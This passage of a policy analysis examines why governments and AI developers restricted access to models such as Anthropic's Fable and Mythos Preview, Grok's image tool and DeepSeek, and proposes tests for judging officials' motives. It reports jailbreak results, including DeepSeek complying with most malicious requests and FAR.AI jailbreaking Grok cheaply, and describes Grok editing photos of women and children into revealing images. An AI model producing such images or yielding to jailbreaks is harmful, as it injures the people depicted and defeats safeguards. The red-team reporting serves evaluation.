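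Herrera and Nolan called the controls an "existential threat" to Anthropic, which had just raised $65 billion and was preparing to sell shares. Investors would have paid less for those shares if they had concluded that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, or that it could lose its best product overnight because of a minor fault. Anthropic could answer the first concern by calling the bypass minor, but the more convincing that argument was, the more reason investors had for the second, because an order over something trivial could easily happen again. Anthropic therefore also had good reason to settle quickly, and its staff were meeting officials almost daily while the company disputed their judgement in public.

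Moussouris gave Anthropic valuable support. She told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that the model had been "working as intended", and said that Anthropic was not paying her. That removes one reason to doubt her, but Anthropic still chose who saw the report, and a reviewer alarmed by the bypass would have been of little use to it. According to Axios, the administration regarded the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether Haiku can write the same exploit.

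### Windsurf and the rival's customer

Developers also restrict access voluntarily, and in 2025 Anthropic did so for openly commercial reasons. Windsurf made a programming tool that let customers choose among several companies' models, and Claude was popular with them. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had given Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all its direct access to the Claude 3 models. Customers could still connect to Claude with their own accounts, and Windsurf could buy some capacity through other suppliers.

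Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gave TechCrunch two reasons. Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers who would stay. He also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

Anthropic probably had to limit some customer's access because it was short of computing power, and chose Windsurf because OpenAI planned to buy it. OpenAI's deal collapsed in July. Another company, Cognition, then bought what was left of Windsurf and announced that Windsurf's users had full access to Claude again. The quick return of access suggests that ownership mattered more than capacity, although Anthropic may have found more computing power in the meantime.

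Jailbreaks played no part in Anthropic's decision, and the company didn't claim otherwise. A supplier is normally free to stop selling to a competitor, and Kaplan was open about this motive. The case is still relevant to safety decisions because it shows that Anthropic will cut off a customer at short notice to protect its own position. The decision would have been much harder to judge if Anthropic had also cited a security concern.

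### Grok's paywall

In January 2026 xAI, as it was then called, restricted a tool after widespread abuse. For about two weeks, users of the social network X had been asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in underwear or less. Grok posted the edited images in public replies. On 9 January it began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images on X. The separate Grok app and website still offered the tool for free.

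X said the paywall was meant to provide accountability. Subscribers have supplied a name and payment details, so the company can more easily identify anyone who breaks the law, which probably deterred some people. But the paywall also made the feature behind the scandal a reason to subscribe, and subscribers could still make the same pictures. The British prime minister's office said that X had simply made the creation of unlawful images "a premium service".

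Less than a week later, X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This measure addressed the abuse itself, though X also kept the paywall. Regulators had by then opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so the company may have been responding to this pressure more than to its own assessment of the harm.

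Most of these users had not jailbroken anything. They got what they asked for because the safeguard was weak or missing. Evidence of misuse, rather than of a jailbreak, therefore prompted the restriction. If anything, the absence of a jailbreak made the company look worse, since it couldn't blame a clever attacker.

### Why did Anthropic limit Mythos Preview?

Anthropic said it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was too dangerous for general release. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Washington think tank IAPS, accepted that reason and urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. Others suspected a publicity campaign. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted one sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate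 the model themselves and that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". A third possibility is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

If Mythos’ cyber abilities were mostly hype, the safety reason for restricting access to it would not hold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and assessed the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities separately from its skill at developing exploits.

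Epoch AI combined about 15 exploit tests into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had mistakenly concluded that the two models were about equal. Several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and some of the tests were too easy to distinguish the two models.

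The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But Anthropic's usage credits had also helped pay for the search, and weaker models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. In the program curl, which people had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought Mythos was better in this area mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

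Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities were not just "hype", and that wide access would probably force software makers to patch much faster. UK AISI tested the model independently and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The test answers the sceptic's complaint that no outsider could check the model's abilities, but it doesn't quite settle how large the step was. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which had published an alarming video about Mythos, put the chance that the model's abilities had been overstated at 50%.

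So Anthropic had a good safety reason, but it could also have had the other two motives. Announcing that a model is too powerful to sell is excellent publicity, especially for a company about to raise $65 billion. The exclusivity also made banks and software companies compete for an invitation. But Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, and it provided its critics with an argument that Sacks used against it in June. A company interested only in attention could have announced the same test results and then opened a waiting list.

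The evidence on whether a shortage of computing power led Anthropic to restrict access is mostly indirect. Anthropic had admitted to a shortage in the Windsurf case less than a year before it limited Mythos Preview. Two months after limiting it, Anthropic released Fable, a model of the same class, to the general public. It must have had enough capacity by then, but its new safeguards were also ready, so the timing fits both a capacity explanation and a safety one. If Anthropic had only been short of computing power, it could have raised the price or limited each customer's use. Instead, it picked organisations that maintain important software, which makes more sense as a way to give defenders a head start. Safety probably determined which organisations got the model, though capacity may have influenced how many.

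A shortage would also have made caution easier, because a developer loses little by turning away customers it couldn't serve anyway. Safety and self-interest would then both favor restricting access, and even people inside the company might struggle to say which one drove the decision.

No jailbreak prompted the limit, but the possibility of one mattered indirectly, because Anthropic had to believe its safeguards would hold before it could offer such a model to everyone.

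Epoch AI's review, published on 11 June, the day Jassy called Bessent, had evidence for both sides of the Fable dispute. Officials were right that the underlying model was exceptional at developing exploits. But the Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable to find flaws, the skill where its lead was least clear, and eight other models could also produce the one exploit it developed.

### The Fable order abroad

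The June order showed foreign governments that they depended on AI they did not control. Nolan reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons". Politicians who already wanted a European AI industry had an interest in making this argument, but the order supported it by shutting out allies along with adversaries.

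Rivalry with China gave officials reasons both to restrict the model and to restore access. If foreign customers had decided that American models were unreliable, some would have switched to Chinese ones, which they can download and keep. Trump seemed aware that restrictions could help China. He told Axios that he did not want to shut Anthropic down because America was beating China "by a lot".

### DeepSeek

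At the end of September 2025, CAISI, a US government body, published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The gap is too wide to dismiss, and it fits what others had found. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which is responsible for promoting American industry, and Lutnick announced the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so the test left out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app. That is a fair way to test an open-weight model, but it makes the comparison with hosted models less fair, because they come with their developers'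 protections.

Governments imposed most of the well-known bans on DeepSeek months before the evaluation and gave different reasons for them. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app at the end of January 2025 because the company had not adequately explained what it did with personal data. Taiwan, Australia and Texas barred it from government devices within days, mainly out of concern that information would reach China. South Korea suspended new downloads in February until the company complied with Korean privacy law, and allowed them again in April.

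On 31 January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. Cisco sells AI security products, so it had an interest in the subject, but the result was public at the time and officials could have cited it to justify banning DeepSeek from government phones. They had little reason to, because such a ban protects the data of the people who carry the phones. It does not stop a criminal from downloading DeepSeek's weights and asking for malware, so the ease of jailbreaking the model was largely irrelevant.

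OpenAI was among those who wanted to go further. In March 2025 proposals to the White House, it described DeepSeek as state-controlled and recommended that the United States and its allies ban the use of Chinese-made models in some settings. OpenAI may well have believed in the danger, but it was also asking the government to remove a competitor that had shaken confidence in American developers by offering a comparable model at a far lower price. This is a clear example of the two motives Yandle described supporting the same rule.

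The same department later treated Fable much more harshly than its jailbreak record would suggest. CAISI's researchers apparently thought Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, while Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI could jailbreak for $58, never faced an order. Officials could reasonably argue that a model's capabilities matter as well as its resistance to jailbreaks, since a weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong one with good safeguards. But that means ease of jailbreaking explains very little about which models governments have restricted.

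### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to stop selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership was also unrelated to any jailbreak. The ban applied even to customers who complied with all of Claude's refusals. Anthropic argued that Chinese law allowed the authorities to compel such companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence agencies.

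The rule also served Anthropic's interest in preventing distillation, though an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic accepted that loss either because it believed the danger was real or because it expected to lose more by strengthening its competitors, and both may be true. Anthropic later found that Alibaba had used Claude on a very large scale, which supports the worry about distillation but also suggests that the rule did not keep a determined competitor out.

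The exclusion brought Anthropic closer to the government's position on China, but Sacks still accused the company of fear-mongering a month later.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

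The draft is almost the reverse of Lutnick's order. It would restrict companies that want to deploy certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of use Lutnick had restricted. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

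These exemptions make it unlikely that jailbreaks were a major concern. A foreigner who knows how to jailbreak a Chinese model could still do so through its website, or download an open-weight version with no safeguards to get past. The draft is better suited to keeping valuable know-how in China while Chinese companies continue selling to the rest of the world. It could still reduce some misuse, such as by keeping a restricted model off foreign servers that Chinese regulators can't inspect. As with the American order, the ministry could plausibly have aimed both to prevent misuse and to stay ahead of a rival.

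## How can an outsider tell what drove a decision?

An outsider can rarely prove why officials or a company restricted a model, but can check whether the stated reason explains what they did. Anthropic's stated reason explains its limit on Mythos Preview fairly well, while the reason given for the paywall on Grok's image tool explains it poorly. The order against Fable 5 makes more sense as a response to the underlying model's capabilities and who might get access to it than as a response to one jailbreak.

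### Motive and justification

Knowing the motive behind a decision isn't enough to tell whether the decision was right. Suppose a fire inspector closes a restaurant because its fire exit won't open. Closing it is right even if the inspector dislikes the owner. Another inspector with no grudge might misread the floor plan and wrongly close a safe restaurant.

An official's feelings hardly matter when anyone can test the official's claim about a danger. They matter a good deal when the official says the danger is secret, because the public then has to decide whether to take the official's word for it. People are in that position with Fable, since the NSA's analysis of the Amazon finding is not public.

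Knowing the motive also helps developers predict the next decision. If officials acted because Fable's safeguards were weak, other companies can protect themselves by strengthening their own, but if Anthropic had annoyed the officials and they acted for that reason, other companies would do better to avoid annoying them.

American courts sometimes reject a decision because the official gave a false reason, even when the evidence would have supported the decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a plan by Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, to ask about citizenship in the census. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The court found that the evidence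 could support asking the question, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived". It also held that having additional, unstated reasons is not enough to invalidate a decision, which is sensible because nearly every official has some.

Anthropic could not easily have used this precedent, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law on which the census case was based. The judges also had internal emails, which outsiders seldom get. But outsiders can still compare the stated reason with the decision, as the judges did, and seven tests help with that.

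How much a test reveals depends on how much more likely its result is under one motive than under another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an observer thinks officials are equally likely to have acted from hostility or sincere concern. If hostile officials would keep their evidence secret 90% of the time and sincere ones 60% of the time, secrecy raises the chance of hostility from 50% to only 60%. Three independent results of that strength would raise it to 77%. But the results may not be independent. An order written in one afternoon may lack evidence, a good fit and an end date simply because the officials were in a hurry.

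### Could anyone check the evidence?

Officials can have good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but they can still show it to someone who can check it. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August, five senators asked the administration how a company could present technical evidence in its defence and whether outside experts could take part in testing. They suggested an unclassified reply with a classified annex.

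The Fable order only partly passes this test. The NSA saw Amazon's findings, and Anthropic learned of them from Amazon, but Lutnick's letter contained no facts for the company to respond to.

Disclosure can mislead when an interested party picks the evidence or the person who checks it. Anthropic's first public description of the Amazon finding left out the exploit, and Anthropic chose the only outside expert known to have read the report. A review by a party neither side chose, such as a judge or a congressional committee with security clearance, would be much better evidence of good faith.

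### Did the measure fit the risk?

A measure that misses much of the danger it is supposed to address may have another purpose. Lutnick's order barred foreigners from Fable but left Americans able to use the same jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, which is harder to explain as a response to the jailbreak. The selected partners with access to Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable was no reason to take it away from them. Officials were worried about which foreign organisations had Mythos, and that would be a reason to restrict it.

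A poor fit between the rule and the problem can also have an innocent explanation. Officials may have known that an export rule was a clumsy way to respond to a jailbreak and used it anyway, because no other power would have let them act on the same day.

International trade law does not require a security measure to fit its aim closely. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled in Russia's favor over its limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel held that governments can largely decide what their own security requires, but that their measures must have at least a minimally plausible connection to it. The Fable order would probably pass such a test too, because keeping a model with exceptional hacking ability away from foreign spies is a plausible security aim. But the test is so easy that passing it is weak evidence about motive.

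A restriction that fits the stated danger may still be self-interested. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain critical software, which suited the danger it had described and was also good publicity.

### Did anyone say what would end it?

Someone who wants a problem fixed will usually explain what counts as fixing it. Lutnick's directive ran "until further notice" and set no conditions. The next day, as Nolan reported, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would repair the fault so Fable could return to general release as soon as possible. That suggests the aim was a repair. But Sacks did not issue the order, and another official had said the model must wait until the government had secured its own systems.

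Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) which criteria would restore access and who would decide. Axios reported that Lutnick, in the 26 June letter that partly lifted the controls, said only that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the terms of the settlement still needed careful scrutiny in July.

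Officials can easily state conditions in bad faith. A demand that Fable block every jailbreak, for example, would have been clear, but no developer could have met it. A vague condition, on the other hand, may be honest if officials do not yet know how bad the problem is.

### Who paid, and who gained?

People are less likely to invent a danger when acting on it costs them money. Anthropic gave up revenue when it excluded Chinese-controlled firms, so the decision is hard to dismiss as a sales tactic. But a company can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, for example by keeping rivals from copying its model.

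Officials lost no revenue over Fable and gained influence over every developer. A person familiar with the order told Axios that its ultimate effect would be that "companies will not screw with the White House". Fox Business cited sources who said the government had told Anthropic that Fable's release would be the first test case for Trump's new executive order on AI. If so, officials had a reason beyond this fault to be strict, because other developers were watching.

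The Bureau of Industry and Security may also have gained from the order. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, answered questions about the order at a hearing on the bureau's budget. S&P Global reported that the bureau wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, although it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A dramatic intervention is useful to an agency in that position. But there is no evidence that the budget influenced the order, and one can find a possible gain of this kind behind almost any official decision.

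The order also worked against the administration's own goal of beating China in AI. The five senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on the US trade blacklist roughly doubled after Fable went offline. An administration that mainly wanted to promote American industry would be very unlikely to have chosen this measure.

Telling people about a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily protect them from it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers got advice from people who had seen the jar more closely, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't have to, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Amazon's investment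 in Anthropic and its rivalry with the company were also public throughout the Fable dispute, but people could not tell from this how far to trust Amazon's report.

### Did the decision follow the evidence?

In the census case, officials began looking for a reason before the one they later gave existed. Outsiders can look for the same pattern elsewhere by comparing when officials learned of a danger with when they started preparing the measure.

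Lutnick signed the Fable order about a day after Jassy called Bessent, which suggests that the jailbreak prompted it. But officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls weeks earlier, and the NSA was pressing for controls before Fable's release, so the jailbreak could have given officials an occasion to do what they already wanted to do. The four House members asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concerns with Anthropic and how long it then waited before issuing the order.

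But early preparation is weak evidence of a pretext. Officials who believe a model is dangerous ought to plan for the failure of its safeguards, and they will act quickly when someone reports one. A delay before a decision is also ambiguous. xAI put Grok's image tool behind a paywall after about two weeks of abuse, and the delay could reflect reluctance, confusion or an attempt to build something better.

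### Did independent experts agree?

UK AISI, which does not sell models, tested Mythos Preview and confirmed that its cyber abilities were a step up. Epoch AI later reached a similar view of the model's skill at developing exploits. Those results make Anthropic's reason for limiting access to the model much more credible.

No comparable review of the Fable jailbreak exists. The NSA and CAISI belong to the government that issued the order, and Anthropic picked Moussouris. Both sides could cite experts, but none was an independent reviewer who had seen the evidence.

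Experts can also agree for poor reasons, such as relying on the same press reports or sharing the same politics. An opinion is stronger evidence when it goes against a person's usual position. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, complained that investors who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering as the Trump administration did it. Their support is weak evidence that the order was justified, just as opposition from people who object to whatever Trump does is weak evidence that it wasn't.

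Technical experts can establish what a jailbreak unlocks, but whether that justifies taking a model away from its customers is a political judgement.

### Were comparable models treated alike?

Trade lawyers have long had to judge whether a government is using a safety rule to protect someone's business. WTO rules let a country restrict imports to protect health, but not as a "disguised restriction on international trade". Australia banned uncooked Canadian salmon, saying it could carry fish diseases. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the ban, partly because Australia let in herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which the judges presumed to be at least as risky.

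A difference in treatment is acceptable if the reason for it relates to the danger. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because discarded tyres collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed, but it exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc. In 2007 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that the ban could protect health. They objected to the exemption because Brazil had granted it to comply with a Mercosur ruling, and tyres from Uruguay pose the same health risk as any others. These trade rules don't govern how a country treats its own companies, but the reasoning also applies to AI models.

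FAR.AI easily jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but failed to jailbreak Fable. Grok and Gemini stayed on sale, which is good evidence that the government has no general rule against models that are easy to jailbreak. The results can't show that officials ignored a worse case in June, because FAR.AI tested Fable with the new classifier and published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on 29 July, a month after Lutnick had lifted the controls.

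GPT-5.5 is a better comparison for judging what drove the decision on Fable. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for it in April, while Fable was taken off sale after Amazon's technique got it to repair some code.

Officials answered that Mythos was more capable. One told Axios that any model at its level or above would have to go through the administration. A standard that covers only such models would halt very few releases, which also answers Anthropic's complaint, in its 12 June statement, that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if applied to everyone.

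In May it was not obvious that Mythos was so far ahead. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that UK AISI had found the two comparable, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. But UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in three. With so few attempts, two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The results on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, are stronger evidence that Mythos was ahead. The newer Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 never did.

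So officials were probably right about the underlying models, and trade judges would accept this kind of reason, but it doesn't quite justify the difference in treatment. The danger a jailbreak adds depends on both how capable the model is and how much of that capability the jailbreak unlocks. UK AISI's jailbreak unlocked nearly everything that GPT-5.5 could do in cyber work. If GPT-5.5 could do half as much harm as Mythos, Amazon's technique would have had to unlock more than half of Mythos's harmful abilities to be the more dangerous jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence that it did, although a single ability that no other model had could matter more than this simple calculation implies.

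OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI's test. Officials may have believed that the update fixed the fault, though UK AISI could not confirm it. In June they complained that Anthropic would neither fix its model's fault promptly nor pause the model. A regulator can fairly treat a cooperative company more leniently, but then it is punishing an uncooperative company for its conduct as well as for the jailbreak, and it should say so.

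The release of GPT-5.6 Sol tests whether officials meant what they said about capability. Sol did better than Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before Sol's launch. Under the official's rule, Sol should have gone through the administration first, and it did. In late June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* that OpenAI had limited Sol to a few vetted users at the government's request. OpenAI then released it widely in July.

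Officials also slowed down OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which is some of the best evidence against the view that they simply wanted to hurt Anthropic. They were gentler with OpenAI, which got a request before general release, while Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties after it. OpenAI also benefited from going second, because it had just seen what could happen. There was a technical argument for leniency too, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that Sol could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. From July, though, the government let both companies sell highly capable models that expert testers had jailbroken.

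The first company subject to a new policy will always look singled out, and officials also act first where they have power. UK AISI tested leading open-weight models and found that the Chinese GLM-5.2 did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that reproduced the exploit in the Amazon report. Lutnick could do nothing about copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded, so his leaving it alone is not evidence of bias.

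The comparisons suggest that officials were mostly concerned about Fable's capabilities. That concern is legitimate, but it isn't the reason Sacks gave, and it would have applied the day Anthropic released Fable, before anyone at Amazon had asked it to fix code. The five senators asked the administration how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and repairable faults from capabilities that are themselves an unacceptable risk. Officials seem not to have made this distinction in June.

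### Four decisions compared

| Test | Fable directive | Limit on Mythos Preview | Exclusion of Chinese-controlled firms | Grok image paywall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone check the evidence? | Partly: the NSA and Anthropic saw the finding, but the letter gave no facts | Yes: UK AISI tested the model | Partly: the Chinese laws are public, but how often officials use them on such firms is not | Yes: Grok posted the images publicly |
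| Did like cases get like treatment? | Doubtful on jailbreaks, better on capability | Yes: Anthropic kept selling its weaker models | Mostly: ownership decided, whatever a firm did with Claude | No: the separate app and website stayed free |
| Did the measure fit the risk? | Poorly as a limit on foreigners, better as a way to withdraw the model | Well | Well against state pressure on firms, badly against false accounts | Poorly: subscribers could make the same images |
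| Were there conditions for ending it? | None in the letter | Loose: Anthropic had to trust its own safeguards | A firm could change its owners | None, but a block for all users followed within a week |
| Who paid or gained? | Officials gained influence over developers | Anthropic lost two months of general sales and gained publicity | Anthropic lost revenue and hindered rivals | X gained a reason for people to subscribe |
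| Did it follow the evidence? | Yes, within about a day, but after earlier threats | Yes: the limit applied from the start | Unclear: Anthropic cited a standing risk | Yes, after about two weeks |
| Did independent experts agree? | None had seen the report | Largely, on the model's abilities | Hard to apply, since the issue is mainly legal and political | Regulators were not satisfied and investigated |

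Counting the passes in each column would be misleading, because one bad result can outweigh several good ones. The evidence against Grok's image tool was public, and xAI acted after the abuse began, but its paywall was a poor response because subscribers could still make the same images. The block that followed fit the harm much better, whatever xAI's reasons for imposing it.

The exclusion of Chinese-controlled firms is the hardest of the four to judge. Its cost to Anthropic makes the stated fear more believable, but a company worried only about competition might have written nearly the same rule.

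In Fable's case, the NSA's analysis would be better evidence than all seven tests. If the agency used Fable to do something that no other public model could do, the government had good reason to act quickly, even if some officials were delighted that the company was Anthropic. If the agency only agreed that a bypass was possible, officials took the model away from its users because of a weakness that every competitor's model also had.
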